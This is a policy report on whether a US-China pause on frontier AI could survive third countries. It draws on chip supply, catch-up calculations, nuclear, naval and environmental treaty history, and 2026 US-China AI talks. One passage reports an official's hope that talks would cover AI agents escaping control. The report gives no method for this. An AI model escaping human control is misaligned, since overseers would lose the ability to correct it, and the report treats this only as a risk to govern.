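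The Gulf states mainly host foreign AI developers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how they use energy and capital to attract them. But the chips in a Gulf data centre may belong to an American company that keeps its researchers and best methods at home. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A host government could seize the data centre, but it would still need skilled engineers to train a frontier model and more chips to keep growing. The war in Iran has added another obstacle. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

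France is closer to being able to act alone, since Mistral trains its own models. In October 2026, after Schwab and colleagues' cut-off date, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, The Next Web reported. The parameter count alone isn't enough to tell whether Large 4 crossed the California threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model that used all trillion parameters for every fragment would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at once and would need far more text to reach it.

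South Korea has its own AI models, and its companies make much of the specialised memory in AI chips. It could therefore weaken a pact by building a frontier model, or help enforce the pact by withholding memory from others.

Britain has many leading researchers, but the best-known British developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Japan was a leader in traditional supercomputing but had only a marginal role in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI's 2025 data. Europe 2031 lists Japan among the countries planning data centres of several hundred megawatts. India has many software engineers and a market large enough to attract foreign data centres, but it would need many more chips to train a frontier model. France, Britain and India also have nuclear weapons, so threatening any of them with force would be very dangerous.

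AI researchers are a little less concentrated than chips. About a quarter of those who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked for employers outside the United States and China, according to a Carnegie study that Newsroom America mentions.

Few of the countries where these researchers work have laws that would stop them from building a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues find that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are legally binding. None of these jurisdictions outside the European Union requires developers to have their models evaluated. A lesser AI power that joined a pause would probably have to pass new laws first.

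### What helps other countries catch up

Open-weight models are the easiest way for a country to gain capability, and according to The Economist, most Chinese models are open-weight. Cloud companies also help spread them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform. But downloading a model doesn't provide the data and methods needed to build a better one.

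Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This can bring a weaker developer closer to the frontier, but copying the best existing model does little to help a developer surpass it.

Running a model of a given quality is also becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, much faster than the average.

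The estimated 13-fold yearly fall is in what a user pays to run a model that reaches a fixed score, after somebody else has paid to develop it. It doesn't show that the cost of building a frontier model falls at the same rate, partly because the frontier normally keeps advancing.

A pause would change the second point, because the frontier would stop moving. The first point would still apply. Training costs fall more slowly, by closer to the two-thirds a year that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a country with 1 per cent of the computation used to train the best models could match them after about 4.2 years without adding any chips. If training costs fell 13-fold a year instead, it would need only 1.8 years. Both figures assume that algorithms keep improving during the pause and that the country can use the improvements.

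Countries can rent computing power as well as buy it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s from 2022 to 2025, and that customers can rent about 9 million of these. A government with money could therefore train a large model without owning a data centre. It would largely lose that option if the chips' owners were in a country that had joined the pause.

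### What slows them down

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American pressure on TSMC and its suppliers could therefore hold back nearly any newcomer.

China has weaker leverage over the same supply chain. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmakers need. If the two powers worked together, a third country would struggle to build a chip industry against their wishes. At present they mostly use their leverage against each other.

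In November 2026, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

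China's draft export controls, published in October, cover 23 AI technologies. As AsiaOne reported, they would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access through websites and apps. They would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. A pact between the two powers would need much stricter rules on open weights.

Smuggling also weakens chip controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the United States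 can't keep chips from its main rival, it may also struggle to keep them from a country it is watching less closely.

### A third country during a pause

An equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* roughly estimates how long a third country would need to catch up. Gan uses it for a follower that breaks out of a pause and learns nothing from the leader, but it works equally well for an outsider that never joined the pause. The third-country results here are this report's calculations, not Gan's.

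As before, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year, because four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research. Suppose that a country is L months behind when the pause starts and has a share s of the leader's computing power. Its catch-up time in months is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12))/√s).

The term 1 − 2^(−L/12) is the share of the leader's past research that it did in the last L months. Because its capacity has doubled every year, it did half of that research in the last year and three-quarters in the last two.

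A country 12 months behind the leader, with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power, has to redo half of the leader's research at about 32 per cent of the leader's capacity. Dividing 0.5 by 0.316 gives about 1.58, and the formula then gives a catch-up time of 16 months. A country 24 months behind, with 1 per cent of the computing power, has to redo three-quarters of the research at a tenth of the capacity, which takes 37 months.

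Both countries would reach the frozen frontier before a five-year pause ended, the first with more than three and a half years left and the second with almost two. By the end of the pause, even the second would be as far past that frontier as the leader could have gone in 21 months at full speed.

Chip controls and leaks change these times a great deal:

| Assumption | 12 months behind, 10% of computing power | 24 months behind, 1% of computing power |
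|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 16 months | 37 months |
| Computing power doubles every nine months | 20 months | 51 months |
| The country gets no more chips | 27 months | 130 months |
| Methods leak | 10 months | 18 months |
| Methods leak and the country gets no more chips | 12 months | 24 months |

Cutting off new chips keeps the second country away from the frontier for almost 11 years if no methods leak, but for only two if they do. The two powers would therefore have to protect their research as well as control chips, and even if they did both, a country like the first would catch up in little more than two years.

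The rows with leaks use Gan's assumed rate for the main follower, which closes about 11 per cent of the remaining capability gap each month. In these rows, as in Gan's model, the pause starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan chose the rate to fit a strong rival only six months behind, which would need 12 months to catch up, or about 20 without leaks. A smaller country with fewer experts might learn more slowly.

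The main calculation may exaggerate how fast chips accumulate. It assumes that a country's computing power doubles every six months for five years, which would multiply it by about a thousand. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson finds somewhat faster growth in the total since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A country outside the pact could hardly match the assumed rate if the two powers controlled the supply of chips.

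But a country could start closer to the leading American companies than its number of chips suggests. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power lies outside the top frontier developers. If a government put all the country's chips into one project, the project could have 10 per cent as much computing power as a leading American company, even if the country had much less than 10 per cent of the American total.

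The model also treats computing power as the main input to research, but a real project could stall because it lacked experienced staff, electricity or good training data. On the other hand, Plan A's pause would not begin until 2035, so lesser powers would have years to prepare.

### Measurements that would show whether the duopoly is lasting

The same equation gives the most computing power, as a share of the leader's, that a country could have without catching up before a pause ended. These limits assume that there are no leaks and that computing power doubles every six months.

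| Length of pause | Country 12 months behind | Country 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 56% |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 years | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Only the first two rows allow other countries to own many AI chips. At the end of 2025, 0.06 per cent of American computing power equalled about 9,000 H100s, slightly fewer than in the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect. A five-year pause between two powers therefore needs controls on other countries' chips from the start, while a one-year pause could probably work without them.

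To use these limits, governments would need to know how many chips each country could use without foreign permission. That count would exclude foreign-owned chips that the owner could switch off and include smuggled ones. National totals don't make this distinction, so they overstate what the Gulf states could do alone and may understate what China could do.

Another useful measure would be the size of the largest training run outside the United States and China, compared with the leaders' runs. If a French or South Korean company crossed 10²⁶ operations while the leaders' runs were growing slowly, the duopoly would be weakening, but crossing that threshold would mean much less if the leaders' runs had grown tenfold in the meantime.

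Another useful measure is how long developers elsewhere take to match a new frontier model, counted separately for those that copied it and those that did their own research. The new American restrictions will test this in China. If Chinese models fall much further behind over the next year, then their developers relied heavily on rented chips and copying, and the two powers could slow a third country by cutting off both. If the gap stays near six months, Chinese developers depend less on outside help than American officials hope, and similar restrictions might do little to hold back a third country with strong researchers and enough chips of its own.

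## What agreements between two powers and among many have achieved

Governments have tried most of the arrangements that the treaty models describe. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces with nobody to enforce the limits, and much larger groups of countries signed treaties on the ozone layer and the climate. Nobody can calculate the first best for nuclear weapons the way Harstad can for identical countries, so depth here means, more roughly, how much a country gave up that it already had or would otherwise have built.

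### What the two nuclear superpowers gave up

| Agreement | Main terms | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later one | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | The United States left in 2019 |
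| START I (1991) | Cut long-range warheads to 6,000 on each side | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Cut deployed long-range warheads to 1,550 on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

The SALT I freeze covered about 1,700 American launchers and 2,350 Soviet ones. The United States could accept fewer because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries went on to add thousands. Congress still objected to the unequal ceilings and asked the president to seek equal ones in the next treaty. An AI agreement with different limits for the two countries could face the same objection.

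The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, required deeper restraint. The United States had planned twelve sites for shooting down incoming missiles, but it finished only one and closed it in 1976 after a few months. The treaty lasted 30 years without inspections, partly because missile defence needed huge radars that satellites could see.

The INF Treaty went further and destroyed weapons that both sides had already deployed. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited former bases and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The complete ban made their work easier, because they didn't have to count permitted missiles of the same kind.

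START I cut each side's long-range warheads by a little over 40 per cent under the treaty's counting rules. It also came to depend on three lesser powers, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where thousands of warheads remained after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Russia would not bring the treaty into force until all three had promised to become non-nuclear states. They did so by the end of 1994, in return for money, reactor fuel and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that nobody would violate their borders.

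So major powers can use incentives to get lesser powers to join. But Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, so a country considering giving up an AI programme for a security guarantee would have good reason to doubt that the guarantee would be kept.

New START required smaller cuts than one might expect from its limit on deployed warheads. When it took effect in 2011, Russia had 1,537 and was already below the limit, while the United States had 1,800 and needed to cut only 14 per cent. The treaty's main benefit was the information the two countries gained about each other's weapons. They carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the weapons' location and status.

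Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. In 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Negotiators can often reach better deals by combining several issues, but an AI agreement tied to trade or Taiwan might collapse in a dispute over either.

The two superpowers therefore reached deep, well-verified agreements without an outside enforcer, as the optimistic view predicts. But the first treaty to reduce their arsenals came about four decades after the nuclear arms race began. The bargaining view predicts such delays, though distrust and poor verification probably contributed too.

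### Why the United States left the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty bound two countries and left every other country free to build the missiles it banned, and China built a great many. In 2017, Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

The United States said Russia was also cheating. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia first tested a new cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed if the missile wasn't meant for use on land. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range below 500 km. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

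Several facts support the Russian explanation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, then spent more than four years trying to change its behaviour before giving it a final 60 days to comply. The NATO allies, who had the most to fear from a new arms race in Europe, agreed that Russia had broken the treaty.

When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, he complained about China as well as Russia. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The next day, the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put new ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months. On 18 August, the Pentagon tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

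American officials had known about Russia's missiles, and for much longer about China's, but the United States had stayed in the treaty despite both. By 2018, though, the White House had a national security adviser, John Bolton, who had long wanted to leave. Russia's violation probably mattered more to the decision than China's missiles, because it took away what the United States was getting from the treaty and gave it grounds for leaving that its allies accepted. The treaty did not bind China, which made staying in it, or repairing it with Russia, less attractive. That disadvantage is easy to exaggerate, since the treaty still let the United States put similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

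Russia had made the same complaint about outsiders. In 2007, it joined the United States in inviting all other countries to accept the ban, but none of the important missile powers did. Lesser powers also contributed to the end of the ABM Treaty, which George W. Bush left because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. In both cases, the two powers kept their agreement for many years while outsiders were weak, but found it less attractive as those outsiders grew stronger.

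The INF case also gives a rough idea of how long detection can take. By American accounts, Russia's tests began in the late 2000s, several years before the public accusation and about a decade before the United States left the treaty. The United States could tolerate the delay because a few dozen extra missiles didn't threaten its ability to retaliate. In Gan's main example, a country that responded this slowly to an AI breakout would be far too late.

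### How the superpowers handled lesser nuclear powers

The 1963 test ban stopped the two superpowers from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect most tests from outside the other's territory. It did not cover underground tests. The superpowers then opened the treaty to all countries, and more than 100 soon signed.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. John F. Kennedy offered to discuss nuclear help for France if it signed, but Charles de Gaulle wanted an independent nuclear force. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

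The superpowers never resumed atmospheric testing, even though France and China stayed outside the treaty. Each country's tests add to total fallout, so the superpowers' restraint achieved most of what full membership would have, and the French and Chinese arsenals were too small to threaten either superpower's position. Stopping also required little sacrifice, because both could test underground. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

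The superpowers also considered using force against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. Six years later, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and this time the Americans were unwilling. An AI pact that relied on joint punishment of outsiders could fail in the same way if the two powers wanted to act at different times.

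The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated better on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Before they could agree, the United States had to drop a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet run jointly by NATO members, because the Soviet Union wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. The two countries then presented identical drafts to the other negotiators.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and those that had not. The second group promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its nuclear materials. In return, its members get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. France and China stayed out until 1992, although France said from the start that it would behave as if it had joined.

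Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are now nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the low number. Many members had never planned to build a bomb, though some, such as Sweden, had seriously explored it. American alliances also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in Taiwan and South Korea.

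Its inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared but missed a large secret programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The treaty's members later agreed on stronger inspection rules, but not every country has accepted them.

A two-power pact with the same design would require much more of lesser AI powers than of its founders. The nuclear precedent suggests that most countries might accept this if they have little prospect of competing and get protection or technology in return. The countries closest to the frontier are most likely to refuse.

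### Five unequal navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 included five countries from the beginning and gave each its own limit on the total weight of its capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
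| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The treaty imposed deep restraint on this one class of ship. The three largest navies scrapped dozens of ships, including several under construction, and stopped most new building for ten years. They needed no inspectors, because ships this large were hard to hide.

The negotiations took less than three months, though the countries disagreed about their shares. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American limit. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60, so the American delegates had no reason to offer more. In bargaining models, uncertainty about what a rival will accept is a common cause of delay, and the Americans had very little of it. The United States and Britain also gave Japan some compensation by agreeing not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

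The navies soon began to compete in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1930, the three largest navies agreed to limit cruiser numbers too, but France and Italy couldn't agree on their relative shares and did not accept the cruiser limits. Japan increasingly resented its lower limit. In 1934 it gave notice that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

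In Harstad's model of identical countries, five members can't sustain an ambitious treaty unless they look further ahead. The five naval powers that agreed to limit their battleships sustained one for almost 15 years, probably because they had different limits and because the three largest navies mattered most. But a country that accepts a lower limit while it is weak may reject it once it is stronger. China could do the same if an AI treaty froze the American lead. Limits on large training runs might also move the competition elsewhere, as the limits on battleships did, perhaps to better algorithms or larger numbers of smaller systems.

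### Ozone and climate

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, a group of chemicals that destroy ozone. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every country eventually joined, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. A treaty among nearly 200 countries can therefore be both broad and deep, which the simple participation game doesn't predict.

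The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would have lost much of its market. The treaty exempted non-members that followed the same rules. Taiwan, which couldn't formally join, limited its CFC use as members did, partly to avoid losing exports.

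China and India didn't sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They joined after 1990, when the members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if both countries took part. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to meet each limit.

The Montreal Protocol's task was unusually easy, though. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had reason to cut its use without a treaty. Chemical companies also found substitutes at moderate cost, while nobody has a substitute for frontier AI.

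The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It set no limits for China or other developing countries. The United States signed but never ratified it.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty resembled Barrett's Getting-Even strategy. A country that emitted too much had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But such a penalty deters a country only if it expects to remain in the agreement, and nothing obliged a country to accept a target for the next period. Canada was far above its limit and announced in 2011 that it would leave. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets.

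Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined, though the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The Kyoto Protocol required more of a smaller group of countries and lost members. Paris attracts members by letting each decide how much to do, roughly as the theory of broad and shallow treaties predicts. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* found that neither treaty had a detectable effect on emissions.

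The ozone treaty also shows that a violation can last for years even when scientists can measure its effects everywhere. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. In 2019, other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run by measuring the atmosphere in this way.

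### A statistical test of depth and breadth

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested whether deeper treaties usually attract fewer members, which a few famous treaties can't establish. They modelled how the terms of more than 200 global environmental agreements affected countries' decisions to ratify them. These terms included monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement and assistance to members.

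Bernauer and colleagues found that monitoring and enforcement terms made little difference to whether countries ratified a treaty, contrary to what we would expect if countries avoided demanding treaties. Countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered assistance or had procedures for settling disputes. The researchers conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

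Their result weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it doesn't refute the treaty models. A treaty can have strict monitoring and still require very little, so these terms are an imperfect measure of depth. Before anyone signs, negotiators may also remove terms that they know would drive reluctant governments away. The resulting treaties could then show no trade-off because negotiators had already taken it into account.

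The finding on assistance is the most useful for AI because it matches the experience of the ozone fund. The finding on monitoring is less reassuring because inspecting AI could expose military secrets, which environmental inspections seldom do.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and China had given no sign of planning otherwise, so the commitment had little or no depth. Neither side offered a way to check it.

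Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). During trade talks in September, US and Chinese officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

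Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Two months later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two governments used different names for the dialogue, even though the White House announced that both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American version refers to a Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese version to an AI Dialogue.

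The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, hoped the talks would cover protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Both countries would gain from controlling these risks, and neither would have to give up much. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He probably meant a treaty with international inspectors.

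The next exchange was due by the end of November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session and no exchange of testing methods. Bessent didn't mention one either when he described the trip's results the next day. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised, or officials may have met without announcing it.

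Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to major operations, a narrower scope that would leave out most of what armed forces do. In Xinhua's report, which doesn't mention a military agreement, Xi called for better communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. By late November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

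| Date | What the two governments agreed | Depth | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Little or none, since it matched existing American policy | None |
| May 2026 | Nothing signed | None | None |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Very low, with no limit on AI development | None, since each side chooses what to report |
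| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Low, unless it rules out weapons that either side was planning | None announced |

The military commitment could become the deepest of these, because if war speeds up, a country that keeps a human in every important decision may lose to one that doesn't. But it would be hard to verify. A rival can't see from outside whether an officer made a decision or just approved a system's recommendation, and either side could remove the officer by changing its software.

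None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI, and both governments continue to compete. The United States tightened its chip restrictions the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a deep pause soon. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

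Modest steps can still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that September's summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later. But SALT I came nine years after the test ban, and the INF Treaty 24 years after it. The hotline probably made crises less dangerous, but nobody can tell whether it helped bring about the later treaties.

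### How much so few cases can prove

Every nuclear treaty between superpowers involved the same two countries. Earlier agreements also shaped later ones, because officials reused inspection methods and learned from mistakes. The record is therefore closer to one long case than to five independent ones. It shows that two rivals can agree to deep restraint without an outside enforcer, but it is too limited to show how often they will.

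The effect of the number of countries is also hard to separate from other differences between treaties. The Montreal Protocol and the climate treaties all had many members, but Montreal also had trade restrictions, payments and cheap substitutes, while cutting emissions under the climate treaties affected almost the whole economy. If Montreal had failed and Kyoto had succeeded, someone could have explained those outcomes just as plausibly.

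A more serious difficulty, raised by Downs and colleagues, is that states tend to sign agreements to do what they already meant to do. Russia was below the New START limit before the treaty took effect, and the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. In 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two sides removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty or inspections. A treaty requiring these cuts, had they signed one first, would now look like one of the deepest in history.

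Countries' behaviour after a limit ended is partial evidence of whether the limit had restrained them. Japan laid down the battleship Yamato, nearly twice as heavy as the old maximum for a single ship, less than a year after the naval limits lapsed. The United States began to build a national missile defence after it left the ABM Treaty, and it tested a formerly banned missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. The limits had evidently restrained both countries. However, countries often leave a treaty because they have begun to want the forbidden weapon, so their later behaviour exaggerates what the treaty had prevented in its earlier years.

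The nuclear record is also an imperfect guide to AI. Once both superpowers had large arsenals that could survive an attack, a small violation couldn't decide a war, so each had time to detect cheating and respond. A successful breakout from an AI pause might be decisive. The naval treaty is a little closer to AI in this respect, because more battleships could win a war, but a battleship took years to build in plain sight. An AI pause would also stop companies in both countries from improving products they sell to the public, whereas warheads had no commercial market.

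US-China diplomacy on AI is too recent and too shallow to test the models. Even if both governments keep every promise they have made so far, that would be weak evidence that they would keep a pause, because no promise has yet required either to give up something it wanted. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If either government cancelled a training run or weapon it had already planned, and let the other verify the cancellation, that would be a better sign of deep restraint than another statement about human control.
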